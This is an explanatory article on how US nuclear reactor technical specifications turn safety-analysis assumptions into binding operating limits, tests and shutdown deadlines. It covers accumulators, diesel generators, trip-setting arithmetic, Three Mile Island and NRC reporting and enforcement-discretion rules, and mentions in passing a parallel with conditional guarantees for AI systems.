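# Nuclear technical specifications: how operating limits enforce the assumptions of a safety analysis, and whether AI deployments could be bound the same way

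## What a safety analysis assumes, and what technical specifications do about it

Technical specifications are the operating limits, tests and deadlines attached to the licence of a US nuclear reactor. The company that runs the plant must obey them and cannot change them without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. They are meant to keep the plant in the state that its accident calculations assume. Before a reactor may operate, its owner has to show by calculation that the plant would survive certain accidents. Every such calculation starts from a description of the plant, including its temperature, its pressure and which pumps are ready to start. A plant can drift away from that description over decades of operation, so the technical specifications turn the most important parts of it into rules for the people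 in the control room.

### A conditional claim

The safety analysis is a set of calculations covering a defined group of accidents, called design basis accidents. The standard example is a broken cooling pipe. For each accident, engineers calculate how badly the fuel would overheat and what radiation dose people nearby would receive, then compare the results with accepted limits.

A safety analysis shows that, for every accident it covers, damage and dose stay within the limits if the plant starts in the stated conditions and the required equipment works. If either assumption is false, that conclusion no longer applies. The plant might well survive an accident anyway, since the calculations include margin, but the analysis does not show that it would.

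A proof about software has the same form. It shows that if a precondition is true when the program starts, a postcondition is true when it finishes. This is a formal guarantee, meaning a mathematical proof that a system has a property, given stated assumptions. If an assumption fails, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. The guarantees that some researchers now propose for AI systems would be conditional in the same way. A reactor analysis supports its conclusions very differently, with physical models and margins instead of deduction, but in both cases someone still has to make sure that the assumptions are true.

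The damage that matters most in a reactor accident is damage to the barriers between the radioactive material and the public. A typical US power reactor has three: the metal tubes, or cladding, around the uranium fuel; the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water; and the containment building that encloses them.

Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, a guide he wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, shows how a specification enforces one assumption of a safety analysis. The reactor in his example has four accumulators, which are tanks of borated water under nitrogen pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the nitrogen pushes the water into the reactor vessel to cool the core while the emergency pumps start up. Three tanks hold enough water to do this, but the analysis assumes that everything in one tank pours out through the break, so the specification requires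 four. Operators must check every 12 hours that each tank's isolation valve is open and that the tank holds between 7,853 and 8,171 gallons, and the nitrogen has to stay between 385 and 481 pounds per square inch. Each check corresponds to something in the calculation. For example, a full tank can't inject water if its valve is closed, and with fewer than three tanks injecting, the cladding could get hotter than the 2,200°F that NRC regulations allow in this accident.

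### Who writes them, who approves them, who obeys them

A company applying for a licence files a safety analysis report that describes the plant and the company's calculations. Section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*, requires the application to include proposed technical specifications "derived from the analyses and evaluation included in the safety analysis report". The NRC reviews the proposal and attaches the approved version to the operating licence as Appendix A. The company is then the licensee, and its operators must run the plant within the limits in the specifications.

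The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives the simplest case, in which the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch and the specification sets the limit at 1,325. Limits are usually derived from the analysis less directly. Applicants can start from the standard specifications that the NRC publishes for each manufacturer's reactors, which put plant-specific values in brackets. Unless another source is named, the figures in the rest of this section come from the NRC's *Westinghouse STS* (standard technical specifications). Many of them are bracketed there, so a particular plant may have different ones.

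### The categories of section 50.36

The specifications begin with safety limits, which bound important process variables, such as temperature and pressure, to protect the barriers. Pressure in the reactor cooling system must not exceed 2,735 pounds per square inch. The centre of the fuel must stay below 5,080°F, a limit that falls as the fuel ages. If a fuel rod gives off heat too fast, a film of steam blankets it and the water no longer cools it properly. The heat flow at which this would happen must stay at least 1.17 times the actual heat flow. If a reactor at power crosses any of these limits, the operators have one hour to bring the variable back within its limit and shut the reactor down. The licensee must then notify the NRC and establish the cause, and may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it.

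An operator cannot be expected to stop a fast pressure rise by hand, so automatic devices must act at set values, called limiting safety system settings. One example is the pressure at which the control rods drop into the core. The licensee must choose each setting so that the automatic action corrects the situation before the variable reaches its safety limit.

Limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) and their tests fill most of the document. The Code of Federal Regulations defines LCOs as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". In practice they also set permitted ranges for variables. Four criteria, in force since 1995, determine which items need an LCO. When an LCO is not met, the licensee must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit.

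One unusual LCO checks the engineers' model of the reactor. Before each fuel cycle, they predict the core's reactivity, which measures how far the chain reaction is from sustaining itself at a constant rate, and how it will change as the fuel burns. The measured reactivity must stay within 1% Δk/k of the prediction, where k is the number of new fissions that each fission causes. The engineers may adjust the predictions to fit the measurements during the first 60 full-power days, but not after that. The difference can exceed this limit even when no equipment is broken. If it does, the licensee has seven days to re-evaluate the core design and the safety analysis and determine that the core is acceptable for continued operation. Otherwise, it must shut down the reactor within another six hours.

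Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the limits and LCOs are being met. The NRC distinguishes between "performing" a test and "meeting" it. A pump that the crew knows is faulty fails its surveillance even if nobody has run the test, and failing a surveillance counts as failing the LCO. A test may run late by up to a quarter of its interval. If the crew discovers that it has missed a test altogether, it may delay declaring the LCO unmet for up to 24 hours or one test interval, whichever is longer, provided it has good reason to expect the equipment to pass.

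The last two main categories are design features and administrative controls. Design features are aspects of the plant, such as materials and geometry, that would significantly affect safety if altered and that no other category covers. The Westinghouse standard lists the site, the reactor core and the fuel storage. Administrative controls deal with the organisation, including who is responsible, what qualifications staff need, which procedures and records the plant keeps, and what it reports.

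### One diesel generator

A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, and the pumps that remove it need electricity, which normally comes from the grid. The safety analysis has to allow for an accident in which the grid fails too. Emergency diesel generators then supply the power. There are often two per reactor, each feeding its own set of safety equipment.

The LCO requires these generators to be operable. Equipment is operable only if it can perform its specified safety function and everything it needs for that function (instruments, controls, power, cooling water, lubrication) can also perform its own. A diesel generator with a working engine but a failed cooling pump is therefore inoperable. Each generator must also have a seven-day supply of fuel, which the crew checks every 31 days. If the tank holds between six and seven days' worth, the crew has 48 hours to top it up. If it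 holds less than six, they must declare the generator inoperable immediately.

The tests are based on what the generator would have to do in an accident. Every 18 months the crew simulates a loss of grid power, and the diesel has to start by itself and pick up its first loads within 10 seconds, at the right voltage and frequency. Another test runs it for 24 hours, including at least two hours at a higher load. A third restarts it within five minutes of a long run, while the engine is hot. Once every ten years the crew starts all the generators at the same time. The diesel's start counts toward the response time of emergency equipment, which the standard definition measures from when a sensor passes its trigger value to when the pump delivers its required pressure, so a slow start delays the cooling water.

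If a diesel generator fails its test, the LCO is no longer met. This does not breach the licence, but the licensee must take a required action, such as repairing the generator, within a set completion time. That time starts when the senior licensed operator on shift determines that the LCO is not met. As an example, Lochbaum suggests that a plant with one working generator might be allowed to run for seven days, and that a plant with none might have to shut down within 12 hours. In one plant's specifications, published by the NRC, the limit with both diesels out is two hours, followed by hot standby within 12 hours and cold shutdown within 36.

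The reason given for allowing that plant even two hours is that an immediate shutdown carries its own risk, which has to be weighed against the risk of running without the diesels. A completion time is therefore a compromise in which the NRC agrees in advance to let a plant operate for a fixed period without equipment that its safety analysis assumes is available.

If the specifications provide no action for a particular combination of failures, a general rule applies. The crew must start acting within one hour and have the reactor in hot standby within seven hours, in hot shutdown within 13 and in cold shutdown, with the coolant at or below 200°F, within 37. The drafters also saw that a licensee with two systems, X and Y, could repair X just as Y broke, then Y just as X broke again, and keep operating indefinitely without ever meeting the LCO or running out of time. The NRC therefore requires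 plants to cap the total time they spend in such a sequence.

### Reasons outside the licence, numbers inside it

The reasons for these numbers are in a companion text, the Bases. An applicant must submit a summary of its reasons with the proposed specifications, but under section 50.36 that summary does not become part of the specifications. In the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse plants, the Bases are a separate volume. The NRC instructs its trainees always to consult the Bases before deciding what a specification requires. Yet a licensee may revise its Bases without a licence amendment if the revision passes the test in section 50.59, which covers changes that licensees may make on their own authority. The requirement for four accumulators is therefore binding, without the Bases' explanation that one tank empties through the break being binding too.

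The specifications are binding because they are part of the licence. A licensee that ignores one has violated its licence, and the NRC can act on that without first showing that anybody was in danger. Changing a specification requires a formal licence amendment, which opponents can contest in a hearing. When the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania adopted new requirements on controlling the water in its reactor vessels, the NRC issued them as amendments 317 and 320 to the two units' licences (*Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3*, 2017). According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, new procedural rules for cases noticed from 3 December 2026 set a track for reviews of about 12 months for licence amendments in general, and a faster track for those that adopt a standard change the NRC has already approved.

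The rest of the safety analysis report is easier to change. Section 50.59 already lets licensees make many changes without asking the NRC first. The proposed rule in the NRC's July 2026 *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would extend this to some changes in calculation methods that now need prior review. The proposal's list of major provisions contains no change to section 50.36.

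Under an old provision of section 50.36, if a licence has no designated technical specifications, the entire safety analysis report counts as its specifications. Changing any detail in the report would then require a licence amendment. Even when only selected assumptions are binding, the amendment process is slow and expensive enough that, as the NRC notes, many utilities have moved less important items into a separate manual that they can revise themselves.

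### The same device elsewhere

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes international nuclear safety standards, calls technical specifications "operational limits and conditions". In Britain, the equivalent requirement is condition 23 of the 36 standard conditions in the *Licence condition handbook* (2017) of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It obliges the licensee to produce a safety case, a documented argument that an operation is safe, and to identify in it the limits and conditions that safety requires. These are called operating rules. Unlike section 50.36, condition 23 has no fixed list of categories for them. ONR decides which rules need its approval, and the licensee must seek approval again to change an approved rule. In guidance from August 2026, ONR tells its inspectors to look for a "golden thread" from the safety case to each rule. They should also look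 for limits that operators can measure, where possible a pressure or a temperature rather than the heat flow at the surface of the fuel, with enough margin that instrument error cannot hide a breach. ONR's *Review of regulation under licence condition 23* (2016) found that the approval process made unnecessary work for both ONR and EDF Energy, which ran Britain's operating reactors, because EDF Energy had to seek approval for any change to a previously approved rule, however little it mattered for safety.

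## 1954 to 1980: deriving operating limits from the safety report

US law has required technical specifications since the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. As the NRC summarised it in the Federal Register (1995), section 182a of the Act makes them part of every reactor's operating licence. They must state the amount, kind and source of the nuclear material, the place of use and the specific characteristics of the facility. They must also include any other information the regulator needs in order to find that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The section does not mention a safety analysis, and Congress left the regulator to work out how the specifications should be chosen.

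On 17 December 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the regulator until its licensing work passed to the NRC in 1975, issued a rule requiring applicants to derive their specifications from the analyses in the safety analysis report. The AEC said it wanted the specifications to concentrate on preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. When applying for permission to build, each applicant had to analyse its own plant and identify the items "directly related to maintaining the integrity of the physical barriers". The limits would therefore come from the engineering of that plant. The AEC kept the power to add any specification it found appropriate, and after 1969 the regulator added a great many.

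The same rule treats the entire safety analysis report as specifications when a licence designates none. This provision appears in the Code of Federal Regulations among the arrangements for older plants. Licences issued before 16 January 1969 kept whatever specifications they had, and either the regulator or the licensee could propose an amendment to update them. The provision makes more sense if we think of the safety analysis report as a long list of statements about the plant, only some of which the accident calculations depend on. Until someone has identified those statements, the cautious course is to enforce the whole list. Deriving technical specifications means identifying them, so that the operator is free to change the rest.

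At first, each applicant wrote its own technical specifications. According to the NRC training manual, these "custom" specifications covered the required categories but differed greatly in technical content, and licensees and inspectors interpreted them differently. In the 1970s the NRC began to publish standard specifications for each manufacturer's reactors. The NRC's *Standardized Technical Specifications for Westinghouse PWRs* (1978) was meant for Westinghouse plants then under review for an operating licence. (A PWR, or pressurised water reactor, keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling.) A standard specification is binding only once it becomes part of a licence, but it saves each applicant from having to invent its own format and makes the reasoning behind the limits easier to compare. The Bases of a later edition, the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications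 Westinghouse Plants* (2005), explain the reasoning for each limit, with bracketed figures that differ from plant to plant.

### From the analysis to a trip setting

The limit on reactor pressure is based on the cooling system's design pressure, which is 2,500 pounds per square inch absolute (measured from a vacuum). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code lets the pressure exceed that value by no more than 10% in normal operation and in the disturbances that engineers expect during a plant's life. The maximum is therefore 2,750 absolute, which the specifications give as a safety limit of 2,735 psig, the pressure on a gauge that reads zero in ordinary air. Before any fuel goes into the reactor, the components must pass a test with water at 125% of the design pressure, so the limit is well below a pressure that the steel has already withstood.

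Fuel limits such as the 1.17 ratio for heat flow are meant to give a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod in the core stays free of the steam film. Operators can't read this ratio off a gauge, but they can monitor reactor power, coolant pressure and average coolant temperature, so the licensee turns the ratio into a curve of those three quantities.

An automatic trip, which drops the control rods into the core, cannot wait until the pressure reaches its safety limit, because the pressure goes on rising while the electronics respond and the rods fall. Analysts calculate this rise and find the highest pressure at which the trip can begin without the peak crossing the safety limit. Engineers call this value the analytical limit. The setting on the actual instrument must be lower still, since the instrument may read less than the true pressure. For a variable that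 becomes dangerous as it rises:

setting = analytical limit − instrument uncertainty − margin

For a variable that becomes dangerous as it falls, such as a water level, engineers add the uncertainty and the margin instead.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the analytical limit is 2,410 psig. The pressure sensor may be wrong by 20 psi in either direction, it may drift by another 15 psi between calibrations, and the electronics may contribute 10 psi. The sensor also reads 5 psi too low whenever its surroundings are hot, as they would be in the accident. Adding all four errors gives 50 psi and a setting of 2,360 psig. That is more cautious than it needs to be, because independent errors will rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction at the same time. The variances of independent errors add, so engineers combine the three random errors as the square root of the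 sum of their squares:

√(20² + 15² + 10²) = √725 ≈ 26.9 psi

The 5 psi is always in the same direction and cannot cancel, so it must be subtracted in full. The setting can then be at most 2,410 − 26.9 − 5, or about 2,378 psig, before the licensee subtracts any further margin. The 18 psi gained over simple addition help the operator because a trip setting close to the normal operating pressure shuts the reactor down for harmless fluctuations, and each unnecessary shutdown stresses the plant.

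This calculation also assumes that the sensor's error and its drift are independent. If heat in the room caused both, engineers would have to add them before squaring, the combined error would be √(35² + 10²), or 36.4 psi, and the setting would fall to 2,368 psig. The 15 psi allowance for drift depends on technicians calibrating the sensor on schedule. A surveillance interval is therefore an input to a trip setting, and a licensee that wants to calibrate less often may have to lower the setting even though nothing in the reactor has changed.

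The trip also protects the reactor only if conditions are close to those the analysts assumed when trouble begins. A reactor that starts out hotter, or with less coolant flow, is closer to overheating its fuel. An LCO therefore keeps pressure, temperature and flow within a narrower range than the safety limits allow.

### The accumulators, limit by limit

The NRC Bases give the reason for each limit on the accumulators, the tanks in Lochbaum's example. In the most demanding large accident, a main coolant pipe breaks completely in two at the outlet of a coolant pump, and water escapes from both open ends. The standard analysis assumes that the plant also loses grid power. The emergency pumps then cannot deliver water until the diesel generators have started, reached full speed and taken on their loads in sequence, and the analysts add two seconds for the signal that starts this process. During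 the delay, the accumulators are the only source of emergency cooling water. They need no signal or operator, and start to empty as soon as the pressure in the reactor falls below their own.

The three tanks that do not empty through the break must cover enough of the core soon enough to prevent significant melting of the cladding or a significant reaction between the cladding and steam. The result must meet the 2,200°F limit on cladding temperature and three other criteria. No more than 17% of the cladding's thickness may oxidise, the reaction with steam may produce no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted, and the core must keep a shape that water can still cool.

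| What the specification requires | What it protects | How often the crew checks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation valve fully open | Injection at the full rate | Every 12 hours |
| No electric power to the valve's motor when the reactor is at or above 2,000 psig | No single fault can close the valve unnoticed | Every 31 days |
| 6,520 to 6,820 gallons of water | The analysis uses 6,468 and 6,879 gallons | Every 12 hours |
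| Minimum nitrogen pressure | The analysis uses this pressure to calculate cladding temperature | Every 12 hours |
| Maximum nitrogen pressure | The relief valve stays shut and the tank stays intact | Every 12 hours |
| Minimum boron concentration | The chain reaction stays stopped without help from the control rods | Every 31 days, and within 6 hours of a 1% rise in volume |
| Maximum boron concentration | Operators redirect the cooling water before boron crystallises in the core | Same as for the minimum |

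The water volumes, which are for a plant with smaller tanks than Lochbaum's, show the correction for instrument error in practice. The permitted range starts 52 gallons above the bottom of the range in the analysis and ends 59 gallons below the top, because the level instruments are not exact. The volume has an upper limit because extra water in the tanks can raise the calculated cladding temperature. It does so in a small pipe break, while in a large break it can raise or lower the temperature, depending on how the space around the core fills and how much water spills out through the break.

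The two limits on nitrogen pressure have different origins. Higher pressure improves the calculated result, so the analysts use the lowest pressure that the specification allows. Any higher permitted pressure would give a result at least as good. The upper limit is there only to protect the tank.

Analysts do not assume that the control rods will drop in after a large break, so the boron dissolved in the water has to absorb enough neutrons to keep the reactor shut down. If there is too much boron, it may come out of solution as water boils away in the core and the boron left behind becomes more concentrated. About 24 hours into the accident, the operators switch the flow to the other side of the reactor to flush the core. Analysts use the maximum boron concentration to calculate when the operators must make this switch.

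Power is removed from the valve's motor so that a fault can't close the valve. If a fault closed one valve while the break emptied another tank, only two tanks would inject, and the analysis depends on three. The crew restores power at lower pressures because it must close the valves during an ordinary shutdown to keep the tanks from emptying into the reactor. Below 1,000 psig the LCO no longer applies, since the coolant would escape slowly enough for the pumps alone to keep the cladding under 2,200°F.

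The completion times depend on how serious the fault is. If one tank has the wrong boron concentration, the crew has 72 hours to correct it, because the water is still there and the effect on the chain reaction is insignificant. For any other fault in one tank, the crew has 24 hours. If the crew misses either deadline, the reactor must be in hot standby within six hours and at or below 1,000 psig within 12. If more than one tank is inoperable, the Bases describe the plant as in "a condition outside the accident analyses", and the general shutdown rule applies immediately.

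A different plant's analysis can lead to different limits. The NRC's *Accumulators*, a set of pages from the specifications and Bases of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, covers a reactor with only two tanks. The analysis again assumes that one empties through the break, so the specification requires both, because a closed valve on the other could leave the reactor with none. Point Beach must also sample its boron within 24 hours of a 5% rise in volume, whereas the standard requires sampling within six hours of a 1% rise.

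More surprisingly, the worst large break at Point Beach is one in which the grid stays on. With full power available, all the sprays and fans in the containment building run, which lowers the pressure there and lets the coolant escape from the reactor faster. The main coolant pumps also keep running while the coolant escapes, which reduces the flow of water through the core. Both effects make the cladding hotter, so analysing only the loss-of-power case would have underestimated the cladding temperature.

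### Why every train must be operable

A Westinghouse plant has two sets of emergency pumps, called trains, and the LCO requires both to be available even though either can supply all the water that an accident requires. This requirement comes from the single-failure criterion, a design rule under which the plant must survive an accident even if one component of its safety systems fails at the same time. For a small pipe break, the analysts assume that the grid fails and that a single failure disables one entire train. The other train must then supply all the water, so both must be available when the accident begins.

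In 1980 the NRC found signs that some licensees misunderstood how this worked. On 10 April Darrell Eisenhut, acting director of its Division of Operating Reactors, wrote to all licensees. His letter, *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), explains that the standard specifications preserve the criterion by requiring all redundant components to be operable. When one is out for repair or maintenance, the plant could still cope with an accident, but it might not if something else also failed. Eisenhut called the time allowed for the repair "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion".

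In the NRC Bases, an emergency cooling train may be out of service for 72 hours, a limit based on a reliability study by the agency. The current rule also allows 72 hours when both trains have failed parts, provided the working equipment can still supply one train's worth of flow. For example, if a high-pressure pump fails in one train and a low-pressure pump fails in the other, the crew can combine the working pumps through pipes that connect the trains. If the remaining equipment cannot supply that flow, the plant is again outside its accident analysis and must shut down under the general rule.

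A few valves could disable both trains at once if left in the wrong position, so the specifications require the crew to lock these valves or cut their power, and to check their position every 12 hours. The crew must also check every 31 days that the pipes are full of water, since pockets of gas could damage a pump or get into the reactor. The pump tests compare measured performance with what the safety analysis assumes, so a pump that runs but performs worse than assumed fails the test.

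Eisenhut's description of repair time fits a train better than an accumulator. With one train out, the plant is safe as long as nothing else fails. With one accumulator out, a large break could leave only two tanks injecting even with no further failure, unless the break is in the loop that the faulty tank feeds. Until the tank is restored, the plant is relying on large pipe breaks being rare. The NRC once allowed just one hour for this condition. The NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.5.1, Accumulators* (2014) records that the agency approved an increase to 24 hours in February 2002, based on a Westinghouse report.

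A completion time reflects the calculations people have done as well as the importance of the equipment. The time allowed for one inoperable accumulator grew 24-fold while the tanks did the same job as before, which complicates Lochbaum's suggestion that readers can compare completion times to see which equipment matters most. He points out that all three of a plant's atmospheric dump valves, which release steam when its pressure gets too high, may be unavailable for 24 hours, and concludes that they matter less than the accumulators. He is probably right about the valves, since a second inoperable accumulator triggers the shutdown rule at once.

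Sometimes analysts have calculated what would happen if an accident began with the plant already over a limit. Small leaks in the cladding release radioactive iodine into the coolant, and the amount can jump for a while after a change in power. An LCO limits the iodine to 1 microcurie per gram in case a tube breaks in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor makes steam for the turbine. Radioactive coolant would then enter the steam side, and some of it would escape into the air. The NRC Bases describe two calculations of this accident. In one, the iodine starts at the limit and the accident multiplies it by about 50. In the other, an earlier jump has already raised it to 60 microcuries per gram. Even then, the dose at the edge of the site stays within the guideline, so the crew may run above the limit for up to 48 hours if the iodine stays within a second, higher limit and they sample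 the coolant every four hours. The crew also takes routine samples every 14 days, and another sample between two and six hours after any large, fast change in power, because the iodine peaks at about that time.

At least one kind of test is an exception. Crews sometimes run the reactor at low power with the pumps off to check how water circulates by itself. The Bases state that these tests "are not bounded by any safety analyses" and justify them from operating experience.

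### Combinations of failures

An LCO normally covers one outage at a time. It may set a deadline for a broken pump in one train, but not for every combination of that pump with other failures, because there are too many. A plant with only 100 safety components would have 4,950 possible pairs, not counting the power supplies and cooling systems those components share. According to the NRC letter, the standard specifications handle these combinations through the definition of "operable" and a few general rules.

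The definition covers support systems, so the failure of a shared cooling system makes every pump that depends on it inoperable, without a separate specification for each case. Not every licence contained these provisions in 1980, and Eisenhut asked all licensees to respond within 30 days with proposals to add them. He also wanted procedures for checking the plant's records as soon as the crew finds that something is inoperable and before it takes anything out of service. Without the second check, a crew could dismantle a working pump while its counterpart in the other train had a known fault.

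The letter contains an early form of the general shutdown rule, which covers combinations that no specification addresses. A pressurised water reactor had to be in hot standby within one hour, in hot shutdown within another six and in cold shutdown within another 30. The current standard also allows 37 hours in total, but gives more time for the first steps. The letter uses the accumulators as an example. Their specification had an action for only one inoperable tank, so the general rule applied if a second was also inoperable.

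Under a literal reading of the definition, every pump and valve that depends on a diesel generator for emergency power would become inoperable when the generator failed, because it would have lost part of its support. The crew would then have to follow the deadline for each one, even though the grid was still powering them all. The letter therefore adds an exception. Equipment that has lost only its emergency power, or only its normal power, still counts as operable if its other power source works and all the equipment that could take its place is operable too. The crew can then follow the deadline for the power source alone. In the letter's examples, this was 72 hours for the loss of one diesel generator and 24 hours for the loss of both grid connections. In the second case, both diesels and all the equipment in both trains had to be working.

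Suppose the diesel generator for train A fails on a Monday. The grid still powers pump A, and everything in train B works, so the crew has 72 hours for the repair. On Tuesday the crew discovers that pump B is broken. Either fault alone would have left time for a repair. But if the grid now failed, pump A would have no electricity and pump B could not run, so the reactor would have no emergency pump of that type. The exception therefore no longer applies, and the crew has one hour to bring the reactor to hot standby.

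## 1979 to 1986: two accidents outside the limits, and the rules for reporting deviations

### Closed valves at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Steam generators need water to carry heat away from the reactor, so the plant had emergency pumps, and its technical specifications required this emergency system to be available whenever the reactor was running. The emergency pumps started, but a closed valve in each of the two pipes leading from them blocked the water. Running the reactor with those valves closed violated the licence, even if nobody in the control room knew they were closed.

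Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the emergency pumps were running. He missed two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he overlooked the other. The crew took eight minutes to discover the problem and open the valves.

Staff had closed the same valves two days earlier for a routine test of the emergency pumps. Investigators could not establish whether the staff forgot to reopen them or somebody closed them again later. If the staff forgot, a test meant to show that the system was ready had disabled it and left a record that the pumps had recently been tested. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that crews made no systematic check of valve positions when shifts changed, so one shift could easily pass such a mistake on to the next. The control room's warning lights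 were also a poor guide. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

The eight minutes without emergency feedwater distracted the crew but had little effect on the outcome. The core partly melted because a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. The control panel showed that the power holding the valve open was off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, and the crew had cut back the emergency pumps that could have replaced it.

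A rule outside the technical specifications had more bearing on the damage. The plant's own procedures required operators to close a backup valve if the pipe leading from the relief valve grew hotter than 130°F. The President's Commission found that the temperature had been well above 130°F and that the backup valve was still open when the accident began. If operators had closed it, the stuck relief valve could not have drained the reactor. The closed feedwater valves violated the licence and left the plant without emergency feedwater, a condition the safety analysis did not cover, but that does not mean they caused the meltdown.

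### What a licensee must report

In 1983 the NRC issued two rules on reporting such events. Section 50.72 of title 10 covers urgent notifications, which power plants telephone to the NRC's operations centre. Section 50.73 covers the written follow-up, the Licensee Event Report, which describes what happened, why, and what the licensee has done about it. The written report was originally due within 30 days. A revision that took effect in 2001 extended this to 60 days from the discovery of the event and set the telephone deadlines below.

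| What happened | Telephone notification | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| The crew departed from a specification in an emergency | Within 1 hour | Within 60 days |
| The crew began a shutdown that the specifications require | Within 4 hours | Within 60 days, if the crew completed the shutdown |
| The plant was in an unanalysed condition that significantly degraded safety | Within 8 hours | Within 60 days |
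| A fault could have prevented a safety function | Within 8 hours | Within 60 days |
| The plant operated in a condition that its specifications prohibit | None for this reason alone | Within 60 days |

A plant is in a prohibited condition when equipment is inoperable and the crew also fails to take the required actions, according to *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020), a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association. An unmet LCO alone is not enough. For example, if an inspection shows that a diesel generator with a 72-hour completion time could not have started for the past month, the plant was in a prohibited condition for most of that month, even though the crew broke no rule that it knew applied. A late surveillance test is exempt from this reporting trigger if the equipment then passes.

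An unanalysed condition is a state of the plant that the safety analysis does not cover. The licensee has to telephone the NRC about one only if it also significantly degrades safety, so the licensee must judge how serious it is. A safety function counts as lost if the plant could not have performed it in an accident. One broken emergency pump normally leaves another train available, but the two closed valves at Three Mile Island blocked the whole system. If the 1983 rules had been in force and somebody had found those valves before the accident, the licensee would have had to call the NRC. The rules could not have made anyone find them, because the reporting deadlines start only at discovery.

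Reporting is separate from whether the reactor may keep running. When an LCO is not met, the licensee makes that decision, provided it takes the required actions, but after a safety limit is crossed, the NRC decides whether the reactor may restart. The Code of Federal Regulations treats the failure of an automatic safety system as an intermediate case, in which the licensee must notify the NRC, review the cause and take appropriate action, which may include shutting down.

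This progression makes sense given what each limit protects. An unmet LCO usually means the plant is less ready for an accident that has not happened. A failed automatic system means the device meant to stop a disturbance may not stop the next one. By the time a variable crosses a safety limit, the operators and the automatic devices have failed to keep it in range, and a barrier against radioactive release may already be damaged. The licensee then has a financial incentive to restart an idle plant, which makes it a poor sole judge of whether the plant is fit to run.

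### Two lawful ways to depart from a specification

Obeying a specification can sometimes be more dangerous than breaking it. The people who set a shutdown deadline or a valve position cannot foresee every accident, and a crew in the middle of one has no time to apply for a licence amendment. Section 50.54(x), which the NRC adopted on 1 April 1983, therefore lets a licensee depart from its specifications in an emergency. The departure must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and the licensee must see no action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

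At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them, and in 2008 some in the industry were unsure whether those managers also needed a licensed operator's agreement. A template for plant security plans, which NRC staff had approved in 2004, required that agreement. In a proposed guidance document, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the NRC said that the rule did not require it. A plant could keep the stricter practice, but a manager without an operator's licence could lawfully decide alone. The NRC based this on the chain of command, so the person overriding a limit may know less about the reactor than the operator at the controls.

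For less urgent cases, a licensee can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion. Suppose a plant has 72 hours to repair a diesel generator and the mechanics need 80. Shutting down at the deadline would put the reactor through a large change in power while the generator was still broken, and the reactor would start up again soon afterwards. The NRC can agree in advance not to enforce the deadline for the last eight hours, although the licensee still violates its licence.

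In guidance to its staff, the NRC (1999) set out what such a request had to contain:

- the specification that the licensee would violate, and how the situation arose
- an assessment of the risk, at least in qualitative terms
- any measures to compensate for the missing protection
- a justification for the length of time requested
- approval by the plant's own safety review committee

The licensee could ask by telephone, on a recorded line, but had to send the request in writing within 24 hours. An NRC regional office could grant up to 14 days for a problem that was not expected to recur. If the plant needed a lasting change to the specification, headquarters decided, and the licensee had to apply for an amendment within 48 hours. The NRC was supposed to issue the amendment within four weeks.

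Plants trying to start up had to meet a higher standard than plants already running, because delaying a startup rarely puts the reactor through a dangerous change. In severe weather, the NRC could also weigh the harm to the public from losing electricity against the radiological risk of letting the plant run. The licensee then had to name the official, in government or another responsible body, who had judged the situation an emergency.

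Licensees may plan their maintenance badly if they expect the regulator to forgive a missed deadline. Discretion also bypasses the public notice that normally comes before a licence amendment. The NRC told its staff to scrutinize repeated requests and problems that better planning would have avoided, and to consider penalties for whatever had made discretion necessary. Staff did not have to grant a request. If they refused, the licensee had to follow the specification, and even if they agreed, it still had to file any event report that section 50.73 required.

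Emergency departures and enforcement discretion both require someone to know that the plant is departing from a limit and to take responsibility for it. An officer must approve an emergency departure, and it must be reported by telephone within the hour. Enforcement discretion requires a written request and has an end date. Neither route existed at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but neither would have applied to the feedwater valves, because nobody had decided to run the plant without them.

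### Chernobyl and the reactivity margin

Seven years after Three Mile Island, the crew of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine also ran a reactor outside one of its operating limits, this time one that directly affected whether the reactor could be shut down safely. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators, and an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted their account. The group revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which includes the findings of a later Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

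The limit was a minimum for the operating reactivity margin. Control rods absorb neutrons and so hold back the chain reaction. The margin is the reactivity the core would gain if the crew withdrew every rod, expressed as a number of standard rods. A margin of 15 means the rods in the core, many only partly inserted, together hold back as much reactivity as 15 standard rods would. Unit 4 had 211 rods. The operating procedures called for a margin of at least 26 to 30 in steady operation at full power. Below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 it had to shut the reactor down immediately.

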